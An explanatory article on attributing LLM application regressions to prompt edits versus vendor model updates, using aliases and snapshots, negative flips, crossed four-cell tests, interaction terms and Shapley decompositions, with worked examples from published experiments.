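# Telling prompt changes from model changes when a language model application gets worse

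## What determines the behavior of a hosted model

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow the words it has received. Many companies that build products on these models rent access from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The vendor runs the model, called a hosted model, on its own computers and answers requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The company writes the surrounding software and the prompt, which is the text of instructions and examples sent to the model with each request. Both the company and the vendor therefore shape the product's behavior, and either can change its part. If the product gets worse after both make changes at about the same time, it is difficult to work out which change was responsible.

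*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likens the prompt to a program and the model to its runtime environment, the system that executes it. But unlike a conventional runtime environment, which stops with an error message when it cannot execute a program, a language model that suits a prompt badly still produces an answer. That answer may be only slightly wrong, so the mismatch can go unnoticed until users complain.

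### From the request to the reply

In a hypothetical online shoe shop, a customer asks the support bot, "Where is my parcel?" Before sending the question to the model, the application puts it into a template, together with standing instructions (the tone to take, the refund rules, when to call in a human) and perhaps a few sample exchanges. A prompt version is one exact text of these instructions, examples and templates, so changing even a comma creates a new one. The definition is this strict because minor changes of phrasing can lead to drastically different outputs, as Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing Shadows*, a review of 72 papers on language models and security. They also warn that different models can work better with different prompts.

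The harness is the rest of the application's code around the model. It looks up the customer's order, selects how much of the earlier conversation to include, and parses the reply. It also provides the model with tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model outputs a call to them. A change to the harness can alter the model's input even if nobody has edited the prompt. For instance, if a programmer halves the number of earlier messages included, the order number may be missing from the input, and the bot will ask the customer for it again.

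Settings travel with the text. Reasoning effort governs how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Temperature governs randomness. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score *z*, and software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27% at T = 1, and about 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. Two related settings, top_p and top_k, cut off unlikely candidates. Vendors are now withdrawing these controls. Google (2026) deprecated all three for its Gemini API in July 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, any request that includes one of them fails from API version 2026-10-21 on. Where a request omits a setting, the vendor's default applies, and a new model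 version can bring a new default.

The request then reaches the serving layer, the vendor's software and hardware between the request and the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this layer includes a request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic that picks each token. A vendor can also place its own hidden instructions ahead of the developer's. The model may therefore work from a longer text than the prompt the developer has on record, and the vendor can change its part without leaving any trace in the developer's records. Even small changes to a system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of a conversation, can affect behavior, as Evertz and colleagues note.

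Developers can sometimes see part of what the vendor controls. Google sells an agent, Antigravity, with built-in tools for reading and editing files. In September 2026, Google released a version that changed the names and parameters of most of those tools. The agent also began editing files by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Developers who ran the tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt their code before the old version shut down.

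The model itself, which sits behind the serving layer, consists of weights, the numbers set by training. A model version is one fixed set of weights. The name in the request does not always identify a single version. Evertz and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT", for example, may cover several versions that differ in architecture, size, or quantization (the precision with which a computer stores the weights).

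Even if all of these parts stay the same, two identical requests can produce different replies, mainly because the sampling logic draws each token at random from the probabilities above. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the reply. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A vendor's machines process many customers' requests together and may add numbers in a different order from one moment to the next, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. A single bad reply is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

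### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

Vendors usually sell a model version under a dated name, called a snapshot. Many also offer an alias, a stable name that the vendor can point at a new version. Pinning means calling the snapshot, so that the model version should not change. In a copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog, OpenAI warns developers to expect changes in behavior between snapshots, since the same messages could work differently on `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. It advises them to pin versions and build tests for their own applications.

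In early November 2023, the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` pointed to the snapshot of June 13, and OpenAI had announced that it would point to a newer one from December 11. A user of OpenAI's forum quoted the documentation in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). An application that used the alias would get the new model that day with no change to its code. OpenAI still offers aliases that move. In *Models*, its catalogue for developers, "Chat Latest" is whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, and "Daybreak Blue" is an alias for a whole class of models with safeguards for defensive security work.

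Anthropic makes the most explicit promise about pinned model names. It says it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and will release any updated version under a new one. The serving layer can still change under a pinned ID. Anthropic says this occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior", and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable ID starts to behave differently. "Minor" is Anthropic's own estimate, and customers cannot inspect the serving layer to check it.

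The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it is pinned, so developers have to look each name up. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. At OpenAI, `o1` is an alias of `o1-2024-12-17`.

Google classifies its model names as stable, preview, latest or experimental. A "latest" name switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. For example, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. Stable models "usually don't change", and Google recommends them for most production applications, but requests for a stable model can also be redirected to a different one. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it had deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash`, a stable model released only eight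 weeks before, and that requests for it now went automatically to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The changelog has no earlier notice of this, although Google may have written to customers.

The same thing then happened to an older, more established model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash` since December 1, 2026. Google gave four weeks' notice, and in mid-September it was still describing the 2.5 models as not deprecated.

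Retirement, the date after which a vendor no longer serves a model version, puts an end to every pin sooner or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot has the date September 29, 2025, reached it 14 months later. The vendors' terms, which they set out in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in Anthropic's page of the same kind and in Google's *Gemini deprecations*, differ a good deal:

| Vendor | Minimum notice | Where the vendor announces it | What a later request gets |
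|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, possibly only 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Email to active users; deprecations page | No access to the model |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Deprecations page; email to active customers of the Claude API | An error (404, "not found") |
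| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews; unspecified "advance notice" for others | Release notes; a table of earliest possible dates | No access, or, for several models in 2026, an answer from a newer model |

The terms can also vary by the platform through which a customer buys the same model. For example, Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. On Google Cloud, a request to a retired model typically returns a 404 error, according to Google's *model versions*. For a team that wants to know what changed, this error is better than an automatic substitute because it stops the application at a known time and for a known reason.

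### Regressions and negative flips

A regression happens when a change breaks behavior that was right before. The team decides what counts as right. If the shop requires the bot to state the refund period correctly and answer in under a hundred words, a new model that writes richer answers of three hundred words is a regression for the shop, regardless of how it scores elsewhere.

Teams usually look for regressions with a fixed set of test items. A negative flip is a single item that the application answered correctly before a change and wrongly after it. Suppose the shop has 200 test questions. The old release answers 160 of them correctly and the new one 164, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. That rise is a net figure. It could come from 16 questions that the new release gets right for the first time and 12 that it newly gets wrong:

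change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / items = (16 − 12) / 200 = 2 percentage points.

The 12 negative flips are 6% of the test set. If they all concern refunds, customers may well see a worse bot even though the average has improved.

Chance alone also produces negative flips. If the bot answers a question correctly 70% of the time, two runs with nothing changed between them will show a correct answer followed by a wrong one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3).

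### Two changes in one release

Suppose the shop's team moves the bot to a new model and rewrites the refund instructions in the same release. Over the next two weeks, complaints rise from 30 to 55 per thousand conversations. The new model may be worse at this work, or the new instructions may be worse. Each might also work well with the old version of the other, but not together. Or the cause may be something else, such as a change to the vendor's serving layer or a sale that brought in angrier customers. The team cannot tell which from the complaint log, because it covers only the old prompt on the old model and the new prompt on the new model. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes changed together, so the data do not separate their effects.

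Teams often edit the prompt because the model has changed, so changing both at once is not always careless. When a model is retired, they have to move to a new one, which may not accept the old request unchanged. For example, some developers used to write the first words of the model's answer themselves, such as an opening bracket to ensure a particular data format. According to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, developers who upgrade must remove these prefilled turns and find another way to get the same effect. Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting and tells developers to guide the model's behavior by prompting instead.

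Prompt and model changes can also coincide without anyone at the shop knowing. For example, the team might have called `gemini-flash-latest` and spent the third week of May 2026 improving its refund instructions. The alias moved to a different model on May 19, but the name in the code stayed the same, and Google's email may have gone to whoever manages the account. Developers can't always look up where an alias points, either. In the forum thread *More detailed information about models*, one developer complained that OpenAI's list of available models does not provide this. Researchers have measured such silent changes by sending ChatGPT the same questions months apart, but a team that is editing its own prompt has little reason to suspect one. It will probably blame the only change it knows about, its own edit. If it then restores the old instructions, the complaints may well continue, because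 the alias no longer points to the old model.

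## Dividing a change between the prompt and the model

The shop's complaint log doesn't cover the old prompt on the new model or the new prompt on the old model, and the team needs scores for both to work out what each change did. A crossed test provides these scores by running all four combinations of prompt and model on the same inputs.

### Four scores and an interaction

Let Y(prompt, model) be the application's score with a given prompt version on a given model version. The score can be any measure that suits the application, such as the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. A crossed test fills four cells:

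| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | Y(old, old) | Y(old, new) |
| New prompt | Y(new, old) | Y(new, new) |

Moving down a column changes only the prompt, and moving along a row changes only the model. Each change therefore has two effects, one for each version of the other part:

- prompt effect on the old model = Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)
- prompt effect on the new model = Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)
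- model effect under the old prompt = Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)
- model effect under the new prompt = Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)

If the new instructions add four points on both models, it makes sense to speak of "the" effect of the prompt. If they add four points on one model and none on the other, there is an interaction:

interaction = Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old).

This is the prompt effect on the new model minus the prompt effect on the old one. It is also the model effect under the new prompt minus the model effect under the old one. Since both subtractions give the same number, nothing in the arithmetic ties the interaction to one change rather than the other. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, a paper written for economists, therefore keeps it as a separate part of the total:

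Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = prompt effect on the old model + model effect under the old prompt + interaction.

An interaction can have an ordinary cause. Perhaps the shop's old model gave terse answers, so the team added the line "Give complete answers" to the prompt. The new model writes at length anyway, and with that line its answers exceed the hundred-word limit. Deleting the line would make the bot worse on the old model and better on the new one.

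The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the old release gets 40% of questions wrong, and the new prompt and the new model each halve the errors. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 80% with either change alone, and to 90% with both. That is an interaction of −10 points, even though the new prompt halves the errors on both models. A team should choose its measure before it runs the test, or it may argue about an interaction that would not appear on another measure.

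### What before-and-after data leave open

A before-and-after comparison gives the total change and nothing else. That is one equation with three unknowns. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, for example, any of these explanations fits:

| Old prompt, new model | New prompt, old model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 80% | The new model costs 4 points and the new prompt makes no difference |
| 80% | 76% | The new prompt costs 4 points and the new model makes no difference |
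| 84% | 84% | Each change alone gains 4 points, but they clash (interaction −12) |

Another million conversations of the same kind would make the 80% and 76% estimates more precise, but they would contain no information about the two missing cells.

### An experiment with five models and four prompts

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, ran every combination of four prompts and five models, so their results contain many crossed tests. The models all belong to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, were released between March 2022 and September 2023, and are now obsolete. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the results show clearly how prompt and model changes can combine.

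The task was to label a text as toxic or non-toxic. One dataset held 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, of which 41 were toxic. The other held 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, of which 74 were toxic. The first prompt (P1) gave a simple instruction and then the text. P2 put the same instruction after the text. P3 began with a description of what counts as toxic, and P4 added two labeled examples to the simple instruction. The researchers set the temperature to 0. These are the accuracies on Civil Comments:

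| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `text-davinci-002` | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.861 | 0.822 |
| `text-davinci-003` | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.915 | 0.733 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | 0.671 | 0.745 | 0.928 | 0.774 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` | 0.688 | 0.518 | 0.733 | 0.820 |

A program that called every comment non-toxic would have an accuracy of 0.959 on this dataset, higher than any score in the table. Accuracy here therefore mainly reflects how often a model raises false alarms. However, Ma and colleagues found similar results with F1, which gives more weight to finding the toxic comments.

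They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update from the older to the newer. With four prompts and two datasets, this gives 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and in 70.2% of those cases it fell by more than five points. These percentages don't estimate how often a real update does harm, because few developers would have made all ten updates, and one weak model can skew the results for every pair that includes it.

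The evidence that prompts and models interact is more informative. In 55% of cases, the same update helped some prompts and hurt others on the same dataset. P1 lost accuracy in 75% of the updates, but P4 in only 45%. On Civil Comments, P3 was the best prompt for each of the first four models, then fell 8.7 points behind P4 on `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. The effect of an update also depended on the task. The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised accuracy on Civil Comments by an average of 11.8 points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

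Ma and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are predictions that went from right to wrong after an update. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions did so. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved accuracy, at least one prediction still flipped from right to wrong. For example, P3's accuracy on Civil Comments rose 7.7 points with the move to `text-davinci-003`, yet 1.8% of the predictions that had been right became wrong.

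Some of these flips could have been due to chance, on comments where the model's label varied from run to run. To check, the researchers ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how much the answers varied. Answers varied more on items that flipped, but 63.8% of the negative flips were on items where all 20 answers were the same, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of them.

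The losses also fell unevenly across data slices, which are groups of test items that share some feature. On GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the discussions but 90% of the negative flips. Among the toxic discussions, those about politics made up 25.7% of the total but 33.3% of the flips. The figures were 21.6% and 33.3% for toxicity aimed at code, and 54.1% and 66.7% for severe toxicity. There were only 74 toxic discussions, so the figures for the smaller slices are based on few cases. Even so, the uneven losses are a good reason to calculate the four cells for each important slice as well as for the whole test set. A shop that looked only at overall accuracy could miss a prompt change that ruins answers to refund questions on the new model alone.

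### Two updates, worked through

Suppose a developer was using P1 through the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` when OpenAI moved it from the March snapshot, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301`, to the June snapshot, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`. At about the same time, the developer replaced P1 with P4. The Civil Comments table gives all four cells:

| | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (old prompt) | 0.767 | 0.671 |
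| P4 (new prompt) | 0.733 | 0.774 |

Accuracy rises by 0.7 points, or seven comments in a thousand, and the developer would probably conclude that nothing much had happened. But the interaction is large:

0.774 − 0.733 − 0.671 + 0.767 = 0.137, or +13.7 points.

Applied alone to the old release, the new prompt lowers accuracy by 3.4 points and the June snapshot lowers it by 9.6. Undoing either change in the new release also lowers accuracy, by 10.3 points if P1 is restored and by 4.1 if the March snapshot is restored. (The paper's text gives P4's gain from this update as 5.1%, but the accuracies in its table differ by 4.1 points.) A developer who tested by undoing one change at a time would therefore credit the new prompt with a gain of 10.3 points and the new snapshot with 4.1, a total of 14.4, when the release had gained 0.7.

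The second case is a real regression. A developer moves from `text-davinci-003` to `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, the replacement that OpenAI offered when it announced the older model's retirement, and switches from P3 to P4:

| | `text-davinci-003` | `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` |
|---|---|---|
| P3 (old prompt) | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| P4 (new prompt) | 0.933 | 0.820 |

Accuracy falls by 11.8 points. A natural way to divide the loss is to make the changes one at a time, on paper, and record what each step adds. The result depends on which step comes first:

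| Change counted first | Prompt's share | Model's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.5 | −11.3 | −11.8 |
| Model | +8.7 | −20.5 | −11.8 |

Both rows add up exactly and use correct measurements. In one, the new prompt did slight harm, and in the other it recovered a good part of what the new model had lost. The prompt's two shares differ by 9.2 points, which is the interaction. All of it counts toward whichever change comes second.

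### Averaging over both orders

Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the usual method, a "walk" that replaces the inputs one by one, and shows that a different sequence can materially change the amount assigned to each input. The remedy it examines comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that the members of a team should share its earnings according to what each adds on joining, averaged over every order in which they could join. For two changes there are only two orders:

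prompt's Shapley value = ½ [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + ½ [Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)].

This equals the prompt effect on the old model plus half the interaction. The other half is counted in the model's share. In the regression above, the prompt's share is (−0.5 + 8.7) / 2 = +4.1 points and the model's is (−11.3 − 20.5) / 2 = −15.9, which again add up to −11.8.

The argument for the average is that no other rule meets a few plausible conditions. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists three. Two changes that always contribute the same amount get equal shares. A change that never contributes anything gets zero. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each change's share for the sum equals its shares for the two scores added together. The shares must also add up to the whole change. The condition about sums lets a team divide the change in each slice of a test set separately and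 combine the results, weighted by slice size, to get the same shares as for the whole set.

This calculation requires more testing because it needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* changes. If the shop's release also included a new harness and a new reasoning setting, the team would have to run 16 combinations to average over the 24 orders in which the four changes could be made.

Economists have argued over the same arithmetic for decades. The 1973 Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition divides the gap in average pay between men and women into a part due to characteristics, such as experience, and a part due to returns, or how much employers pay for those characteristics. In an invented example, men have 12 years of experience and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women have 10 years and earn $1 an hour for each. The gap is $24 − $10 = $14 an hour. If the two-year difference in experience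 is valued at women's rate, characteristics explain $2 of the gap and returns explain $12. At men's rate, characteristics explain $4 and returns explain $10. The $2 difference between the two results is the interaction, (12 − 10) × (2 − 1).

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces an earlier version to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published two formulas in 1955. One uses the average of the two groups as the reference, and the other reports the interaction separately. With two factors, the first formula gives the same result as averaging over the two orders. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) builds a general framework on the Shapley value, and *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) still recommends a version of it to economists whose results depend on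 the order.

In *Decomposition methods*, Giesecke and Jann describe the alternative of keeping the interaction separate, once from the women's position and once from the men's. Each version estimates what would happen to one group if it had the other's characteristics or pay rates. For an application, the two positions are the old release and the new one. In the March-to-June example, the new prompt and the new model both look harmful from the old release (−3.4 and −9.6 points) but helpful from the new release (+10.3 and +4.1 points).

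### Whether "which one caused it" has an answer

Averaging produces a single number for each change, but that number may not describe anything real. Biewen makes this objection with the example of an outcome that two people can achieve only together, where it would be "nonsensical" to ask what percentage each contributed. A method that replaces one factor at a time will still produce percentages. Biewen also proves that the order of replacement makes no difference only if every interaction is zero.

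The objection applies to Shapley values as well. They divide the total loss fairly between the two changes, but they don't predict what will happen if the team acts on them. In the hypothetical clash, where accuracy falls from 80% to 76% although each change alone would raise it to 84%, the Shapley value of each change is −2 points. Yet no experiment the team could run would show a 2-point loss from either change. Adding one to the old release gains 4 points, and removing one from the new release gains 8.

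The reply is that the team usually wants to know what to do next, and the crossed test answers that without dividing anything. Each cell is the result of a possible repair:

| Action after the release | P1 to P4, March to June snapshot | P3 to P4, `text-davinci-003` to `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both changes in place | 77.4% | 82.0% |
| Restore the old prompt only | 67.1% | 73.3% |
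| Restore the old model only | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Restore both | 76.7% | 93.8% |

In the first case, the developer should leave the release alone, or at least not undo half of it. In the second, restoring the old model recovers nearly all of the loss. The Shapley values for the first case, +3.45 points for the prompt and −2.75 for the model, are a poor guide. They suggest that going back to the March snapshot would help, but it would lower the result by 4.1 points.

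This reply works for repairs that the team has tested, but the best repair may not be in any of the four cells. On the June snapshot, P3 scored 92.8%, far above either prompt in the first example, and a crossed test of P1 and P4 would not have included it.

The reply also doesn't help people who are asking about responsibility rather than repairs, such as a manager who wants to know whether the team's prompt work was any good, or a customer in a dispute with a vendor. How much they can learn from a crossed test depends on the size of the interaction. In the second example, the model's share is −11.3 points in one order and −20.5 in the other, so it is fair to blame the model for the regression even though its exact share is uncertain. In the first example, both shares change sign with the order, so neither the prompt nor the model can fairly be singled out for blame. P1 worked better than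 P4 with the March snapshot and worse with the June snapshot. Experiments are needed to show how often current models produce interactions large enough to reverse a sign.

### Other causes, and what a comparison group removes

So far only the prompt and the model have changed, but in a live application the users' questions change too. Suppose the shop's bot answers 90% of parcel questions and 60% of refund questions correctly. In an ordinary week, a fifth of the questions are about refunds, and overall accuracy is 84%. During a sale, that share rises to half, and accuracy falls to 75% even though the bot hasn't changed.

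*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) also divides a change between two causes, the inputs and the mechanism that turns them into outputs. It proves that if the mechanism stays the same, its Shapley value is zero in every case. For the sale, all nine points would go to the change in questions. A crossed test avoids the problem by running all four combinations on the same inputs, but its results then apply only to similar questions.

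Fixed inputs do not protect against changes in the serving layer. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns of "version-drift confounding", in which a vendor updates a model or its API between two rounds of data collection and researchers mistake the result for an effect of their experiment. A team faces the same risk when it compares this week's scores with last month's. It should run all four combinations of prompt and model during the same period, with requests to each mixed together. A fault that lowers every score equally then drops out when the team subtracts one combination's score from another's. But the test cannot distinguish a fault that affects only the machines serving the new model from an effect of the model itself.

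Settings can cause the same confusion. Lin gives the example of studies that compare two conditions at different temperatures, and of one that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. Any difference in the answers in that study could have come from the language or the assigned culture. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed each simulated group to answer in both languages. A developer whose new model comes with a new default temperature has to set the temperature explicitly, where the vendor still allows this, or count the model and its default as a single change.

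For live traffic, a team needs a baseline for the new release. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) explains a change in a running system's metric by comparing the metric with its value at an earlier time that should be similar, such as the last hour or the same point in the previous week. This accounts for daily and weekly patterns, but a sale that began on Monday would still distort the result.

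A comparison group does better. Suppose the shop had kept a random tenth of its customers on the old prompt and the old model. Complaints rose from 30 to 55 per thousand conversations among customers who got the new release, and from 30 to 42 among those who did not. The release then accounts for

(55 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 13 complaints per thousand,

and the other 12 come from whatever affected everyone, such as the sale. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Random assignment makes this reasonable for customers' moods and questions, but it does not guarantee it for the vendor's machines, since the two groups use different models.

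The comparison group must also call a pinned snapshot. If both groups use an alias, the vendor's update reaches both, and the subtraction removes the model's effect along with the sale's, leaving only the effect of the new prompt on the new model. Even with pinning, two groups cover only two of the four combinations of prompt and model, so they show the effect of the whole release but not of each change. Dividing the 13 complaints would take four groups, one for each combination.

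In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) call for placebo controls as a further safeguard when explaining a shift in a model's behavior, to separate the effect of a specific intervention from general drift. At the shop, a placebo could be a second group that also keeps the old prompt and the old model but goes through the release procedure as if something had changed. If its complaints differ from those of the comparison group, the team learns how large a difference chance and the release procedure can produce.

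### When the old model can no longer be run

This assumes that the team can still run the old model. Once the vendor has retired it, nobody can measure Y(old, old) or Y(new, old) again. The team may have a record of Y(old, old), because the old prompt ran on the old model for months. A record of Y(new, old) is much less likely, because people tend to rewrite a prompt after moving to a new model and have no reason to try the new prompt on the old model.

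A team with three cells can measure the changes from the old release to the new one in one order, but not in the other. Ciaperoni and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A model that answers medical questions tells users to seek urgent help in 85% of emergencies. Additional training raises this to 90%, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. In this order, the training gains 5 points and the prompt loses 70. But nobody has tried the step-by-step prompt on the original model, and the three known figures fit two possibilities. If the prompt also scored 20% there, it would be harmful with both models. If it scored 85%, it would be harmful only because the training made the model react badly to it.

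It is possible to calculate how much the missing cell matters. Take the move from `text-davinci-003` to `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` again, and suppose the developer had never run P4 on the old model. The unknown accuracy, *u*, could be anything from 0 to 1, so

interaction = 0.820 − *u* − 0.733 + 0.938 = 1.025 − *u*,

which is at least +2.5 points and could be more than 100. The prompt's Shapley value could lie anywhere between −42.6 and +7.5 points. The extremes are unrealistic, since P4 was a sensible prompt, but to narrow the range the developer would have to assume something about how it would have done on the old model. That assumption, and not the data, would then decide how much of the blame the prompt gets.

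What the team can measure also depends on its old records. If it saved its test questions and the old model's answers, it can run the same questions on the new model with the old prompt and grade both sets of answers the same way. The difference is the model effect under the old prompt, plus the effect of any change in the serving layer since then. If the team saved only a weekly accuracy figure from live traffic, it can't rerun the questions behind that figure, and a different mix of customers could explain the gap. With no records, the team can fill in only the new model's column of the table.

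That column is enough for choosing a prompt. Returning to the old model is no longer a fix, so the team only has to choose a prompt for the new one, and it can compare prompts there at any time. In the example, P4 beats P3 on `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` by 8.7 points, whatever P4 would have scored on `text-davinci-003`. To also learn how much of the regression came from its own rewrite, the team has to run the new prompt on the old model before the retirement date.

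## Controlled experiments that vary prompts and models

The toxicity experiment produced large interactions, but it used obsolete models and a single yes-or-no task. Newer experiments cover more recent models and more varied work. Some researchers keep the prompt fixed and upgrade the model, while others tune a prompt on one model and then run it on another. Few of them set out to run a crossed test, but their published results sometimes cover all four combinations of prompt and model.

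### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

A travel company may want its assistant to remind customers about visas, and the model may do this by default even if the prompt never mentions it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested what happens to such unstated requirements when the model changes. They used three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 requirements for each. The candidates came from prompts on the internet, a language model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and mistakes in the output of smaller models. The researchers kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

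Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The selection rotated from prompt to prompt, so the researchers could compare results for the same requirement with and without an instruction. A script or a language model checked each output against all 20 requirements. On a sample that people also checked, the model's verdicts matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular situations, such as warning about the weather. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by an average of 22.6%.

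To study updates, the researchers ran the prompts on three 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Most results improved or changed by less than 1% after an update, but 22.9% got worse. Losses of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between GPT-4o's May and August snapshots, for example, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

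The researchers chose the 60 requirements and the prompts themselves, so the percentages are not estimates of how often updates damage real products. A developer who knows which requirements matter most may state them all. But the comparison between stated and unstated requirements is fair, because the rotation put the same requirements in both groups.

### How a prompt comes to rely on one model's defaults

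According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually write a prompt by trying a first version, looking for mistakes in the output and adding instructions to correct them. They have no reason to add instructions for behavior that is already right. The finished prompt is therefore partly a list of corrections for the old model's mistakes, and it relies on that model's default behavior for everything it leaves out. A new model with different defaults can then produce worse output from the same prompt.

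Suppose the shoe shop's old model repeats the order number in 98% of its answers without being told to, and the new model does so in 60%. An instruction to repeat the number would raise the rate to 99% on either model, a gain of one percentage point on the old model and 39 on the new one. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 38 points. A developer who tried the instruction before the update would have seen almost no benefit and probably deleted it.

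This kind of regression is hard to find by studying the prompt. Comparing the old and new prompt versions does not reveal it, because the instruction is missing from both. Ablation, which removes one part of a prompt at a time, cannot identify a missing part either. It is also debatable whether the fault lies with the model or the prompt, since the model's behavior changed but the prompt never specified the lost behavior.

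Stating every requirement in the prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. In the same study, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only that one. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% on GPT-4o and 79.7% on Llama 3.3. The rate fell much further for some requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. For example, the rate for "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3% on GPT-4o.

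The researchers had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. On Llama 3.3, it raised average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41–45%, mostly by dropping instructions the model did not need. Such a prompt relies on one model's defaults by design, so a team would have to repeat the search for the next model. It would also have to keep testing the dropped requirements, since a new model may not meet them unless the prompt states them.

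### Two grading prompts on six model families

How a prompt organizes the work can matter as much as what it leaves out. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared these grades with human ones from two public collections, dated 2019 and 2020. The models came from six families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama, and all ran at a temperature of 0.

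The researchers used two existing grading methods. In UMBRELA, the model considers several aspects of relevance and gives a grade, all in response to a single prompt. In EXAM, a model first writes questions that a relevant passage should answer, then rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage being graded answers each one. These ratings determine the grade. The researchers reused the questions written by the oldest model in each family so that the questions wouldn't change along with the model.

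Newer models were not consistently better graders, and the same update could help one method and hurt the other. The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is an example. These figures are the percentages of grades that exactly matched the human ones in the 2019 collection:

| | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.80% | 35.63% |
| EXAM | 38.95% | 45.06% |

The four cells form a crossed test with an interaction of 45.06 − 38.95 − 35.63 + 55.80 = 26.28 points. If a team had replaced UMBRELA with EXAM while upgrading the model, accuracy would have fallen by 10.7 points. If the team counts the prompt change first, that change lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the model change raised it by 6.1. If it counts the model change first, that change lowered accuracy by 20.2 points and the prompt change raised it by 9.4. The order therefore determines which change appears to have caused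 the loss. The interaction was 22.6 points in the 2020 collection, so the reversal is unlikely to be specific to one set of queries.

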